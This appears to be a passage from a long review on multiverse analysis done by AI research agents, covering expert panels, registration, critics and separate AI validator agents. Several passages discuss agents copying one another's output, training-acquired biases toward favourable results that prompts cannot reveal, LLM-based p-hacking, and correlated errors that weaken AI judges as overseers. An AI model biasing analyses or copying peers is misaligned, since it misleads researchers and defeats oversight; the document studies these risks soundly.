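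Less is known about which options agents miss when they draw up a whole set of specifications. In the blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher describes giving Claude Code a published study of how people label images and asking it for a multiverse with very little guidance. Most of the output varied the statistical model by adding or removing random effects and interactions, and Claude Code also suggested varying the prior. This is one anecdote, but an agent that treats a multiverse as variations on the statistical model could easily neglect exclusions and measurement, which mattered so much in the fertility and technology studies. Omitting an option can also have a large effect on the results. In Gao and Xiao's later assessment of ten papers, one paper's support share was 10% when every specification included a certain control and 46%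 in a second AI model's set, which never included that control.

### Review and imitation

In Gao and Xiao's pilot, criticism from AI reviewers did little to reduce disagreement among the agents' estimates. Two reviewers, one running on Sonnet and one on Opus, rated each report and commented on its weaknesses, and the agents then revised their work. In the revision, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Across all six questions, 28% of the estimates moved towards the group's median and 36% moved away from it.

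Review can be useful without producing agreement. If two measures are equally good, reviewers have no reason to push everyone towards one of them. But the lack of a common direction suggests that the comments did not identify a better option that the agents could recognise.

Next, Gao and Xiao gave every agent the five highest-rated reports and asked for another revision. Where agents using the same kind of measure converged, the spread among them fell by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence to imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars, and no single argument about the merits of the two measures could justify both moves. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, as in the top-rated reports, which could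 have been reasonable deference to better work.

They had already taken precautions against copying at the first stage, because agents in trial runs without isolated workspaces had found and copied one another's output.

Imitation can also bias the set of specifications. Someone who wants a particular specification to dominate may only need to show the agents a few highly rated reports that use it, without telling them to use it. The result would look like a consensus of 150 analysts, although most of them would have taken their method from the same five reports. Well-cited papers may have the same influence on agents that can search the published literature, but the pilot did not test this.

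### What remains untested

None of these experiments tested an agent that chooses a whole specification set and is rewarded for its support share. In the pilot and in the experiments by Bertran's and Huang's groups, each agent submitted one main estimate per hypothesis, and the researchers created the multiverse by combining the runs. It is unknown how often an agent choosing a whole set would add near-copies or pick convenient defaults.

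A prompt is also an imperfect substitute for a reward. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their prompts along with code and data. This would expose a request for confirmation, but not a preference that the model had acquired in training, when the visible prompt might be entirely neutral. The size of a prompt's effect also cannot predict the effect of training, because a model processes a prompt once, while training can reinforce the same choice over thousands of tasks.

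The experiments also leave open whether agents can foresee which options will produce the result they are aiming for. Bertran and colleagues' agents could look at many results before deciding which to report, so they needed no foresight. Huang and colleagues' model had to write its code before seeing any data, but it had no result to aim for. To test foresight, researchers could have agents commit to a set of specifications before opening the data, with some aiming for a positive effect, some for a negative one and some for neither. The researchers could then run a much wider set and see whether the groups with an aim had left out the specifications that would have counted against it.

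Selection after seeing the results is easier to measure. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes rerunning both the agent and its analysis on random subsamples of the data, to estimate how much more often the agent selects an analysis when the result happens to look favourable. The method can then correct the statistical results for that tendency. The paper argues that the correction is needed even for agents that show some caution about searching for significance, because caution offers no statistical guarantee. But the method detects selection only if the agent's choices vary with the data. An agent that had learned in training which options usually give favourable results might choose the same ones in every subsample, and the reruns would then show no selection.

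The experiments also cover only a handful of questions, mostly in finance and social science, and it is unclear how the results apply to the more capable models the companies have since released. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, distinguish an analyst's ability to find sound methods from the willingness to follow them when the answer is unwelcome, and argue that reliable analysis needs both. More capable models should overlook fewer options, but they may also find better justifications for the options that suit their users, which could make deliberate bias harder to detect.

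## Authors, expert panels and critics as boundary setters

People who don't trust a research agent to choose its own specifications can make the choice themselves. In most multiverse analyses the researcher already does this, and *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* treats it as the normal case. A panel of outside experts or critics of the claim could also choose the specifications. These groups know different things about the data, want different things from the result and are likely to overlook different options.

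### Authors

Authors usually know their data best. They know, for example, which question confused participants and why a week of measurements is missing, and an outsider who doesn't know this may propose an option that makes no sense. But authors also have the most to gain from a clear result. Simonsohn and colleagues call analytic decisions "defensible, arbitrary and motivated", and think these decisions probably bias results towards the story the authors want to tell. Authors are also badly placed to notice their own habits, such as a software setting their laboratory has used for years.

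The usual safeguard is registration, in which authors deposit a dated plan in a public archive before they see any results. For a multiverse analysis, Short and colleagues want the plan to list the specifications and explain how the authors looked for forks and options, why they admitted or rejected each one, and how they will summarise and test the results.

A reader who compares the registered plan with the paper can see whether the authors changed the set of specifications afterwards. In the example of sleep and exam marks, 15 of 24 specifications supported the claim. If only one of the eight specifications under the third outlier rule is among those 15, an author who drops that rule after seeing the results raises the support share from 15/24 (62.5%) to 14/16 (87.5%). The comparison reveals this change, as well as near-copies of specifications added late or a switch to a more flattering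 significance threshold.

Authors can still add options after registration. *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, an online guide, recommends including these later options, even those suggested by a referee, and stating whether each option came before or after registration. If a referee proposes a fourth outlier rule that adds eight specifications, none of which supports the claim, the authors can report that 15/24 specifications support it in the registered set and 15/32 (47%) in the extended set.

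A registration date is informative only if the authors didn't know the results on that date. This is doubtful with a research agent, because its training text may include published findings from the same data. Hullman also notes that a coding agent can turn a published paper into a multiverse with little effort. The agent or its user could therefore preview the results by running several candidate sets of specifications in an afternoon, then pick one and register it the next morning with a genuine time stamp.

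Locking the data until the plan is archived would stop researchers from looking at the data early, but this is impossible when anyone can download it. Researchers can instead register the plan before the thing it will be tested on exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes this for studies that use a language model to label or generate data, where a researcher can try many configurations until one gives the desired result. The researcher uses current models to settle the procedure, commits to it and to a list of eligible future models, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

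This reduced the problem in the paper's experiments but did not remove it. Four of the six models released after registration still had at least one configuration that gave the manipulated result. The paper also discusses the objection that a researcher could privately register many configurations and report only the one that works. If each of 20 registered configurations had an independent 10% chance of working on the next model, there would be an 88% chance that at least one worked. An archive that made every registration public would make this much harder.

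For a survey, the equivalent would be to register the specification set before the next wave of data comes out, which might mean waiting a year or more. Nobody could then preview the results, but an agent could still use what it had learned from earlier waves.

### Expert panels

A panel can bring in people with less at stake in the result. In a 2025 tutorial, Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions*, describe how to build a specification set this way. A core team organises the work in four steps:

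1. The core team states the research question and the purpose of the multiverse, and decides whether to vary the data processing, the statistical analysis or both.
2. The team collects options from published papers and from a survey in which experts describe how they would handle the data.
3. The team breaks these answers down into forks and options, puts the steps in order and sets aside combinations that make no sense. At this stage a single mention is enough to put an option on the list.
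4. Experts see all the options at each fork and mark each one as appropriate, not appropriate or "don't know". They then rank the ones they consider appropriate. The team admits the options that pass a threshold, such as approval by more than half of the raters.

*ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on analyses by AI agents, describes the tutorial as a way of crowdsourcing which specifications are equivalent. But the raters judge whether options are appropriate, not whether they are equivalent. A rater can find two options appropriate and still think one is clearly better. The ranking records that preference, but a set built by majority approval ignores it. In their own case study, Heyman and colleagues instead tried to secure equivalence at the first step by fixing the statistical analysis and varying only the data processing, though they acknowledge that processing choices can also be nonequivalent.

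### The word-priming study

The case study concerns semantic priming. People recognise "dog" as a word faster if they have just seen "cat" than if they have just seen "car". The size of this effect varies across word pairs, and Heyman and colleagues asked whether pairs with a strong effect in English also have a strong effect in German. They had reaction times from 8,808 people for 1,000 matched pairs. The core team decided in advance to standardise each person's reaction times, calculate the priming effect for each pair in each language, and correlate the two sets of effects.

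The team took the options from 34 published papers and 64 usable survey answers from experts, after discarding three more answers because the respondents had relied on ChatGPT. These sources produced 18 forks with two to 25 options each, for a total of 1,703,116,800 specifications. The team then invited the same experts to judge the options, and 56 completed the second survey.

Heyman and colleagues used the ratings in two ways. They first built one specification per rater from that rater's favourite options. They dropped three of the 56 because these did not end with the correlation. The other 53 gave correlations from 0.20 to 0.33, all statistically significant. Next, they took every option that at least 29 of the 56 raters had approved. This gave 11,520 specifications, which they ran with the steps in two different orders. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.31, and all were significant.

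The result is therefore robust to these processing choices, but the study was an easy test of the method. Heyman and colleagues suggest that the very large sample may explain why the exclusion rules mattered so little. The study shows that a panel can produce a usable set of specifications, but it does not show that a panel can settle a dispute when results differ across specifications. The study took about 15 months, including ten days of computing.

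The larger set had a narrower range of results partly because of one fork. Some experts had proposed Silverman's test, which identifies people whose reaction times cluster around more than one typical speed, so that the analyst can exclude them. Specifications with this test tended to give lower correlations. Eighteen raters approved of the test, ten rejected it and 28 said they didn't know. Under the majority rule, "don't know" had the same effect as "no", so the test missed the threshold even though 64% of the raters with an opinion had approved it. The alternative, keeping these people in the sample, received 28 approvals and also missed the threshold, by one vote. The core team left out the test, which in effect kept these people in the sample.

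The panel also didn't prevent redundancy. It approved five cut-offs for deleting implausibly fast responses, at 50, 100, 150, 160 and 200 milliseconds. Each is reasonable by itself, but few analysts would think they needed both 150 and 160, and the survey didn't include a question about that.

Raters may also have read quickly. They judged 84 options in a median time of 56 minutes, or at most about 40 seconds per option, although some may have prepared their answers offline. The team mistakenly worded one option as removing people with unusually few time-outs, when it meant unusually many, and 68% of raters marked that option as appropriate. Many of them probably understood what the team had meant, but nobody can tell how many noticed the error. The team dropped the option from its analyses.

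The raters were all collaborators on the project that had collected the data, and they earned co-authorship by completing both surveys. These ties gave them no obvious reason to want a particular correlation, but a panel with a similar connection to a contested finding would be less neutral. The core team kept a good deal of control, since it worded the options, translated them into code and chose the threshold. Heyman and colleagues recommend registering such choices where possible and accept that some subjectivity will remain.

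### Combining the judges

A small example shows the effect of the threshold. Three judges consider five specifications, a to e. The first accepts a, b and c, the second accepts b, c and d, and the third accepts c, d and e. Only b and c support the claim.

| Rule for admitting a specification | Specifications admitted | Support share |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges accept it | c | 1 of 1 |
| At least two judges accept it | b, c, d | 2 of 3 |
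| At least one judge accepts it | a, b, c, d, e | 2 of 5 |

Support for the claim is 100%, 67% or 40% depending on the rule, although the judges and their opinions are the same in every row. A fourth rule, admitting every specification and weighting each by its number of votes, would give 5/9, or 56%. A stricter rule can also lower support. If a and e were the supportive specifications instead, support would be 0 of 1 under unanimity, 0 of 3 under majority rule and 2 of 5 if one judge were enough.

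As a panel grows, it becomes less useful to require either a unanimous vote or just one vote to accept an option. Suppose the judges decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of accepting a sound option. Three judges will all accept it about half the time, but ten will do so only 11% of the time. If one vote is enough, a panel of 56 will almost certainly accept a poor option, even if each judge has only a 10% chance of voting for it.

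The published ratings from the priming study show the same pattern. The table gives the size of the specification set, for one order of steps, under different rules:

| Approval needed from the 56 raters | Specifications |
|---|---|
| One rater | More than 1 billion |
| More than half | 11,520 |
| More than 60% | 64 |
| Every rater | None |

Approval ranged from 7% of raters for the least popular option to 93% for the most popular, which was removing people who always pressed the same button. Heyman and colleagues suggest raising the threshold from 50% to 60% if a set is too large to run. Here that would cut the 11,520 specifications to 64. It would also leave a second fork with no approved option, and the core team would have to decide what to do about it. The conclusion would stay the same, because all 11,520 specifications gave a significant correlation. In a study with divided results,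 the choice between 50% and 60% could determine the conclusion.

Whoever convenes the panel has to choose how many votes a specification needs, because no calculation identifies the right threshold. Requiring unanimity suits someone who fears that bad specifications will distort the summary, while requiring only one vote suits someone who fears missing a good one. The convener should choose before seeing the votes or the results, since anyone who has seen the votes can work out which specifications each threshold would admit.

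### What expert agreement is worth

Agreement is strong evidence when the judges could easily have reached different answers. In 1857 four scholars independently translated an Assyrian inscription that none of them had seen before, and their versions matched almost perfectly. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) cites this as an early case of the multi-analyst approach. Translators are very unlikely to produce the same wrong text by chance, but two raters choosing between "appropriate" and "not appropriate" will often agree by chance. They will agree even more often if they learned from the same textbooks.

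The effect of shared training can be put into numbers. If n judges make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, their average opinion is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For 56 judges and a correlation of 0.2, this is 56/12, or about 4.7. Recruiting more people from the same background would hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for a panel of this kind.

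Short and colleagues warn that expert consensus can carry the same journal bias as precedent. Majority voting also penalises unfamiliar methods, so a better method that few people have learned would probably fail. Half of the priming raters did not know whether Silverman's test was appropriate, and about 30% said the same of two median-based exclusion rules, which narrowly passed.

Still, shared training is also why experts are worth asking. When 93% of the raters want to exclude people who pressed the same button throughout, they are probably right, and their agreement has little to do with fashion. Agreement deserves less weight when the only reason anyone can give for an option is that other papers use it. Panel organizers can find this out by asking for reasons along with votes. The priming survey did not require raters to give reasons.

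A panel can also vote only on the options it is given. In the human experiment on immigration and welfare, the organisers classified the teams' choices after the work was finished. According to *ForkSCOPE*, the choices and other factors they identified explained 2.6% of the variation in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Even a list drawn from completed analyses can miss a lot, so experts who approve every item on a similar list may still leave out what matters most.

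Recruiting a more varied panel helps offset shared training. Aczel and colleagues suggest that studies of what drives analysts' choices should recruit analysts who differ in discipline, experience, loyalty to a theory and interest in the findings. Heyman and colleagues caution that a wide invitation brings in unorthodox ideas but may lower the average quality. Researchers could also go directly to people who think the claim is wrong.

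### Critics

Critics often know the field as well as the authors do, and they have a reason to look for unfavorable specifications that the authors would rather leave out. But critics are just as likely to overlook specifications that would support the claim.

One critic can be enough to show that a conclusion depends on the analysis, without a large panel or a support share. Aczel and colleagues describe two articles in the journal *Surgery* that used the same data to ask whether surgeons can prevent infections by putting the appendix in a bag before removing it through a small incision. One found that the bag reduced infections, and the other found that it did not. The analyses differed in the patients included, the outcomes measured and the covariates adjusted for, but the choices in both were reasonable.

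When critics' options go into a common set with equal weight, either side can shift the result by adding more options. In the sleep example, a critic could push the support share from 62.5% to below 10% by adding 16 outlier rules that never support the claim. Defenders can respond by adding near-copies of options that do support it. Linde and colleagues imagine someone calculating the mean of a billion observations a million times, each time leaving out a different observation close to the mean. They call the problem of too many questionable specifications "flooding the zone", and want analysts to debate which options are equivalent before combining them.

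Agents can now produce extra specifications with little effort, so the limit on this kind of contest has to come from the reasons a critic must give. Okubo suggests a possible rule for admitting specifications, which is to run the multiverse "only within causal worlds someone is prepared to defend". This rule covers disputes about covariates, but disputes about measurement and exclusions would need an equivalent. For measurement, a critic could have to show that a proposed questionnaire measures the trait at least as reliably as the one already in the set.

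Reporting each side's set separately removes most of the incentive to flood the pool with specifications. Suppose 15 of the authors' 24 specifications support the claim, but only two of the critics' 24 do. The pooled share is 17/48, or 35%, which describes neither set. Separate shares of 62.5% and 8% show the disagreement, and readers can look for the analytic choice that causes it. Twenge's and Orben's teams in effect gave readers this kind of comparison, but in separate papers three years apart.

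Critics must also be able to find the specifications they object to. This is hard in very large sets, such as the 3.6 billion political science estimates that Auspurg criticised. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that current ways of presenting a multiverse do not help readers interpret individual specifications, and attributes much of this problem to the usual charts.

### What field standards require

A field could avoid case-by-case disputes by writing down what every analyst must justify. Existing guidance mostly sets requirements for the reasoning and leaves the choice of options to the researcher.

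Short and colleagues ask analysts to record every fork they identified, every option they considered, and which combinations they rejected and why, so that readers can check for double standards. If the steps could reasonably run in a different order, analysts should repeat the assessment for each order, because two options may be compatible in one order but not in another.

They also describe a test that doesn't depend on opinion in the same way. The analyst sets a minimum standard of data quality in advance, such as a level of reliability, and includes every specification that meets it. The standard can't be effect size, because a biased measure may produce a larger effect than a sound one. Someone still has to choose the criterion and the threshold, and the test may exclude a poor but common method that a critique would need to include.

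*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) proposes grading the justification for each decision by level. A choice reaches the higher levels when the analyst can base it on patterns in the data or on a theory of the process that produced them. The paper concedes that established theory can rarely justify every decision. When reasonable options lead to conflicting conclusions, it recommends that researchers treat the conflict as a "red flag" that they know too little about the subject to rely on the planned analysis.

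For studies with several analysts, Aczel and colleagues recommend ten practices, many of which would also suit a panel of raters. The organisers should justify how many analysts they recruit and who is eligible. They should present the research question without revealing which analysis they prefer or what they expect to find, and keep the analysts from discussing their work until all the first reports are in. They should also tell analysts from the start what could lead to an analysis being excluded. The final report should state how many analyses the organisers excluded and why, with the results of those analyses in a supplement. Aczel and colleagues also mention simulated or blinded data as a way to keep the results from swaying analysts. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) used a similar consensus process to develop *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a reporting guideline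 for expert panels in biomedicine.

The ten practices came from a panel of 48 experts, who agreed strongly on them. They rated each practice from 1 to 9, and no practice had a median below 8. The experts had already commented on the drafts and edited them, which Aczel and colleagues think may explain the consensus. The organisers had also invited everyone they knew of who had run a multi-analyst project, so the panel probably included few people who doubted the approach. Even so, the panel could not agree on how to determine the number or eligibility of analysts, how best to assess whether an analysis is valid, or how to measure robustness. Under the guidance, the people who run each study make those decisions.

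## Separate AI agents as judges of what is admissible

In Gao and Xiao's system, the AI agent that decides which options are admissible neither proposes them nor runs the analysis. It is therefore a validator, a judge separate from the analyst. It applies one written standard to every paper, costs little and gains nothing if a claim holds up. But when Gao and Xiao had another company's model judge the same ten papers, the two models disagreed on about a third of the options and four of the ten conclusions.

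### From a list of options to a set of specifications

Gao and Xiao call the ten management papers A to J to protect the authors' reputations. For each paper, one agent records the main claim and the published estimates behind it. A person reviews this record before the run starts, because it determines what will count as support. Another agent must then reproduce the published estimates from the paper's own data, which it did for all ten.

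The next agent lists the forks and options. It is instructed to include options it suspects are wrong and to leave the judging to others. Each option has to refer to a named variable or file, so the agent can't propose an analysis that the data don't allow. It listed between 138 and 266 options per paper.

The validator rates every option valid, questionable or invalid and writes down a reason. Gao and Xiao built its rubric from the three conditions that Simonsohn and colleagues set for specification curves:

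- Construct consistency: the option must estimate the same quantity as the paper's main claim. If it changes the estimand, the system may keep it under a separate label but leaves it out of the support share.
- Statistical validity: the method must suit the design of the study. An option is invalid for the main analysis if it calculates the margin of error at a finer level than the one at which the treatment was assigned, adjusts for something measured after the treatment, or uses units that have already had the treatment as a comparison group.
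- Non-redundancy: the validator merges options that are algebraic restatements of one another.

The redundancy test is narrow. Two outlier rules with slightly different cut-offs are not algebraically the same, so both can pass.

Of the 1,857 options for the ten papers, the validator rated 952 valid (51%), 624 questionable (34%) and 281 invalid (15%). The system drops the invalid options and admits a limited number of the questionable ones, marked as such. Del Giudice and Gangestad would probably have treated many of the questionable options as Type U decisions and moved them to a separate analysis. Gao and Xiao used much the same procedure in the study of 324 finance papers, and admitting questionable options made little difference on average. The mean support share was 23% for specifications built only from valid options and 24% for all specifications of the same papers.

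Before any agent estimates an alternative specification, the validator also chooses which forks to vary and sets the method of inference. A short program then checks that every option has a rating, that the set has an acceptable size and that the method of inference is written down. The program can't check whether the ratings are right, and no other agent reviews them.

The code gets a closer check. One agent writes the script that runs the specifications, and another compares the script with the validator's list and recomputes three results chosen at random. Across the ten papers, Gao and Xiao's reviewing agents found five errors that made results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. For example, two scripts would have produced plausible numbers despite their errors. One labelled an invalid procedure as a randomization test, and in the other, the real effect had contaminated a placebo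 test, which looks for an effect where there should be none.

Corrections at this stage can still change the conclusion. Paper A studies a policy that took effect on a single date, and the validator chose a test that compares the estimate at that date with estimates at other dates. The code review found that the data around many of the nearest comparison dates included the real date, so the comparison dates were moved further away. This changed the p-value of the joint test of all 216 specifications from 0.09 to 0.035 on one measure and from 0.12 to 0.006 on another. The correction was reasonable and Gao and Xiao disclose both results, but a rule fixed in advance offers less protection if reviewers can revise it later.

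### A second company's model

Gao and Xiao used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to list and rate the options, then repeated the procedure under a blind protocol with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They matched 334 options by hand between the two runs, and the models gave the same rating to 221 of them (66%). In 17 cases, one model rated the option valid and the other rated it invalid. In the other 96 disagreements, one model rated the option "questionable".

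If both models had assigned ratings at random in the overall proportions of the first run, they would have agreed about 40% of the time. Their actual agreement rate of 66% is well above chance but modest for a judge whose rulings nobody reviews. That rate also excludes every option that only one model proposed. The models agreed more often on how to estimate an effect (74%) than on what to measure and whom to include (60%).

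| Paper | Support share, first model | Support share, second model | Gao and Xiao's comparison of the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | Differ, because of the inference method |
| B | 9% | 30% | Agree: right direction, weak significance |
| C | 3% | 6% | Agree: not significant |
| D (main outcome) | 78% | 0% | Differ, because of the inference method |
| E | 0% | 0% | Agree: no support |
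| F (secondary analysis) | 20% | 0% | Agree |
| G | 17% | 6% | Agree: borderline |
| H | 0% | 38% | Differ, because of the inference method |
| I | 10% | 46% | Differ, because of an omitted fork |
| J | 47% | 0% | Agree: no convincing effect |

The count of six agreements depends on how Gao and Xiao read the results, since the two models' shares of supportive specifications sometimes differ widely even when their conclusions match. For Paper J, 47% of the first model's specifications supported the claim, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened. The second model's version of the published analysis gave an estimate close to zero. Both runs cast doubt on the claim, but a reader who saw only the shares would think the runs disagreed.

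In Paper H, the treatment was assigned at random, but there were few groups. Paper H reported a significant result using a wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates data with no effect by multiplying the model's errors by random weights, one weight per group. The first validator chose randomization inference, which redraws the treatment assignment many times and checks how often chance alone gives an estimate as large as the real one. None of the 180 specifications was significant by this test, and the smallest p-value was 0.12. The second validator chose the bootstrap, and 38% of its 120 specifications supported the claim.

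A good argument against relying on the bootstrap here is that it compares the published estimate with zero, so it can't detect bias in the specification. The published specification didn't adjust for a difference that already existed between subgroups. As a result, when Gao and Xiao's agents redrew the assignment with no effect built in, it still gave estimates that averaged about four fifths of the reported one. With the adjustment, the estimate fell by about 40% and was far from significant. Yet a third model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also chose the bootstrap and rated the randomization test questionable, on the grounds that the test might not isolate the right effect. A majority vote among the three models would have favoured the bootstrap by two to one.

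In Paper I, the case mentioned earlier, the first model required a control in every specification and the second model never listed it. The control allows for separate trends in the groups the paper compares, which were already drifting apart before the treatment by almost as much as the published effect. The two runs also calculated the margin of error differently, so the control may not explain the whole gap between 10% and 46%. Each set includes the control in all of its specifications or in none, so a reader of either report alone couldn't tell how much it mattered.

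The three models agreed most on questions where textbooks also agree. In Paper B, the decisive question is the level at which to calculate the margin of error. When a policy applies to whole regions, for example, people in the same region are not independent evidence about it, so the calculation has to treat each region as a unit. All three models reached the equivalent ruling for Paper B. They disagreed on Papers A, D and H, where several methods have serious defenders. For A and D, the third model declined to approve any method for the main p-values.

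### Ruling out the published analysis

Gao and Xiao tell the validator to judge a paper's own choices as strictly as any others. For each of Papers A, C and D, it rated one of the paper's headline choices invalid. The validator can therefore remove the published analysis from the set of analyses meant to test it.

Paper E shows how much can depend on this judgment. It studies a treatment that reached different places at different times, and its published estimate partly compares places that have just been treated with places treated earlier. Suppose a policy adds one point to outcomes in its first year in the late places. In the same year, it is still raising outcomes by three points a year in the early places. The comparison gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the policy appears harmful even though it helped everywhere.

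Gao and Xiao's agents broke down Paper E's published estimate and found that it came entirely from comparisons of this kind. They scored the published specification separately from the main set of 108. In the main set, 78% of the estimates were in the opposite direction, and none supported the claim, even under three versions of randomization inference. The second model's set didn't support the claim either.

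The exclusion looks right in this case, but the validator didn't have to work out the principle because Gao and Xiao had written it into the rubric. Whoever writes the rubric therefore settles many disputes in advance. If a similar paper showed that the treatment takes full effect at once and then stays constant, earlier adopters might be a reasonable comparison group. A validator that applies the rule mechanically would miss this exception.

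Removing a flawed method may also leave sound alternatives that disagree. One of the finance papers studies a law that states adopted at different dates, and the validator replaced the published method with three newer ones that avoid the faulty comparison. The claim held in 100% of specifications using the first method, 81% using the second and 2% using the third, for an overall support share of 61%. If the validator had also rejected the third method, the share would have been about 90%.

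The validator had excluded at least one of the authors' own options in 259 of the 324 finance papers, either by rating it invalid or by fixing the fork at another option. To measure the overall effect of such exclusions, Gao and Xiao had an agent rerun these papers' sets with the excluded options restored, which they call a companion grid. Across 251 claims, the mean support share rose from 23% to 26%. It rose for 115 claims, fell for 77 and stayed the same for 59. Among specifications that used the authors' option at every restored fork, the mean was still only 28%.

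On average, then, the validator's rejection of the authors' options doesn't explain the low support. However, the companion grid keeps the validator's method of inference, the choice the models disagreed about most in the ten management papers. When the agents had reproduced a claim using the authors' method of inference, the published specification remained significant under the validator's method only 81% of the time. The comparison is also less informative for claims that the agents couldn't reproduce from rebuilt data, because the published specification supported those claims only 14% of the time, so restoring the authors' options could hardly raise support.

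The same two researchers ran the finance study and the ten-paper assessment, with similar rubrics and mostly with Anthropic's models, so the finance study does not independently confirm the assessment. Each paper in the finance study had one run and one validator, so nobody knows how much another model's ratings would have differed.

### What the validator is allowed to know

A validator that could see the results might reject options because of them. In the finance study, the agents that rebuilt and checked the data could not estimate the treatment's effect. The agent that listed the options could not see the validator's ratings. No agent could read a published critique, comment or replication of the paper it was analyzing, and the system blocked 6 to 49 sources per paper for this and similar reasons.

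Under these rules, the validator still reads the published estimate and the agents' reproduction of it before it rates anything, and it may run small checks on the data. It can therefore identify the direction of the claim and may be able to predict which options would weaken the result. Gao and Xiao add that most of the papers, and published critiques of some, were probably in the models' training data, and they say they can't tell whether an agent is analysing a paper or recalling it.

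Researchers could check the validator for bias with the reversal test described earlier. They would give it the same options twice, once with the sign of the published result reversed.

The program that checks the sets stops the validator from including invalid options at the forks the validator varies, but not at those it holds fixed. As a result, every specification in 40 of the 324 sets includes an option rated invalid, in most cases the paper's own.

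### Separate roles and shared errors

Dividing the work removes some opportunities for bias. The agent that lists options can't guarantee that the ones it prefers are admitted, and the validator can't choose among them by their results because it doesn't see the alternative estimates. Dividing the work also helps catch coding errors. In the finance study, the first code audits found errors that made the estimates unreliable in 49 papers, and agents fixed them all before the final check.

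A bad ruling on admissibility is harder to catch than a coding error. A second agent can recompute a number, but a ruling often has no agreed answer to check against, and the second agent may share the first one's assumptions. In both studies, the agent that listed the options and the validator ran on the same model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models are especially likely to make the same mistakes if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, so upgrading the validator won't necessarily make it more independent.

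Using models from several companies helps, but less than the number of models suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the formula in the previous section, ten such judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

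Different AI judges can make the same errors even when they use a written rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of model built for judging. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one of these judging models had made with confidence, even when told to avoid the overly literal reading that might have caused them. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

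Looking inside the models doesn't seem to help much either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), 15 models judged the same claims, and the errors in their answers had a correlation of 0.25. Probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its answer, were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated (0.28).

None of these experiments asked models to rate statistical options, but they suggest that when two validators agree, as they did on 221 options, some of the agreement may come from shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring this with a small set of trusted examples. For validators, these could be simulated studies with a known answer, like Del Giudice and Gangestad's. Gao and Xiao also want a benchmark of sound findings, null results and studies with deliberate flaws. Without one, nobody knows how often their system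 raises a false alarm.

Shared errors do less damage when models propose options than when they vote on them. A missing control reaches the list if just one model thinks of it, so Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models. Both validators for Paper I would then have seen the trend control. Combining proposals wouldn't help with an option that every model overlooks, such as the relative changes that none of the 150 agents in their pilot used.

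Judging each option correctly can't show whether an analyst picked a convenient combination. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents analysing immigration data reached opposing conclusions, yet 86% of their reports passed an independent AI review of methods, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. The paper therefore proposes an "m-value", the probability that a plausible analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one, which agents estimate by sampling many analyses. By this measure, 13.5% of the human analyses in the original immigration project were among the most extreme 5% of plausible analyses. But the agents decide what counts as plausible when they sample, so their shared omissions also affect the m-value.

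### Deriving forks from finished analyses

*ForkSCOPE*, published in September 2026, takes its list of forks from analyses that people and AI agents have already completed, and leaves a person to judge admissibility. It was tested on 223 analyses of the football data, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. The software extracts each decision from the code and treats two decisions as the same option if swapping them would leave the analysis unchanged. It then groups two options into the same fork if an analyst couldn't sensibly use both in one script.

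This produced 317 forks with 777 options. Only 17 forks were "pivotal", meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and that the analyses were meaningfully split between the options. At one minute per option, a person could review all 777 in about 13 hours.

A list written in advance would have missed many of these decisions. Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions into 21 fixed categories, but a third of the 1,120 items fitted none of them. Someone who read only the written reports would also miss many decisions, since the agents' reports reflected about 64% of the decisions in their code and the human teams' reports about 53%.

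The person in charge, whom the developers call the garden owner, settles doubtful cases and decides which options are acceptable. A viewer shows the owner how strongly each fork is associated with differences in the results, but not the direction in which each option moves them. The owner can see, for example, that the method of calculating standard errors mattered most for the agents' verdicts, but not which method favoured the hypothesis. This should make it harder to reject an option because of its result. The original reports contain the results, though, so the protection depends on the owner not looking them up.

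ForkSCOPE also evaluates options one at a time, so the owner can reject a faulty one and keep the rest of the analysis. Bertran and colleagues' auditor accepted or rejected whole analyses.

The approach can only show options that some analysis used, and all 204 AI analyses came from a single model. The software also relies on Claude models to sort the decisions. When its developers repeated the grouping step on identical input, the number of forks ranged from 281 to 317. The differences were mostly in rarely used forks, and all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one build reappeared in another. The developers haven't yet tested the system with outside users, so they don't know whether hiding the direction of the results improves people's rulings. The owner still needs a standard for deciding what is acceptable.

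### Author replies and human rulings

Gao and Xiao want people to treat an assessment as evidence that can be challenged, not as an automatic verdict. They suggest that authors run one voluntarily before submitting a paper. If an admitted specification overturns the conclusion, the authors could explain why it doesn't suit their study or accept that the conclusion depends on which specification is used.

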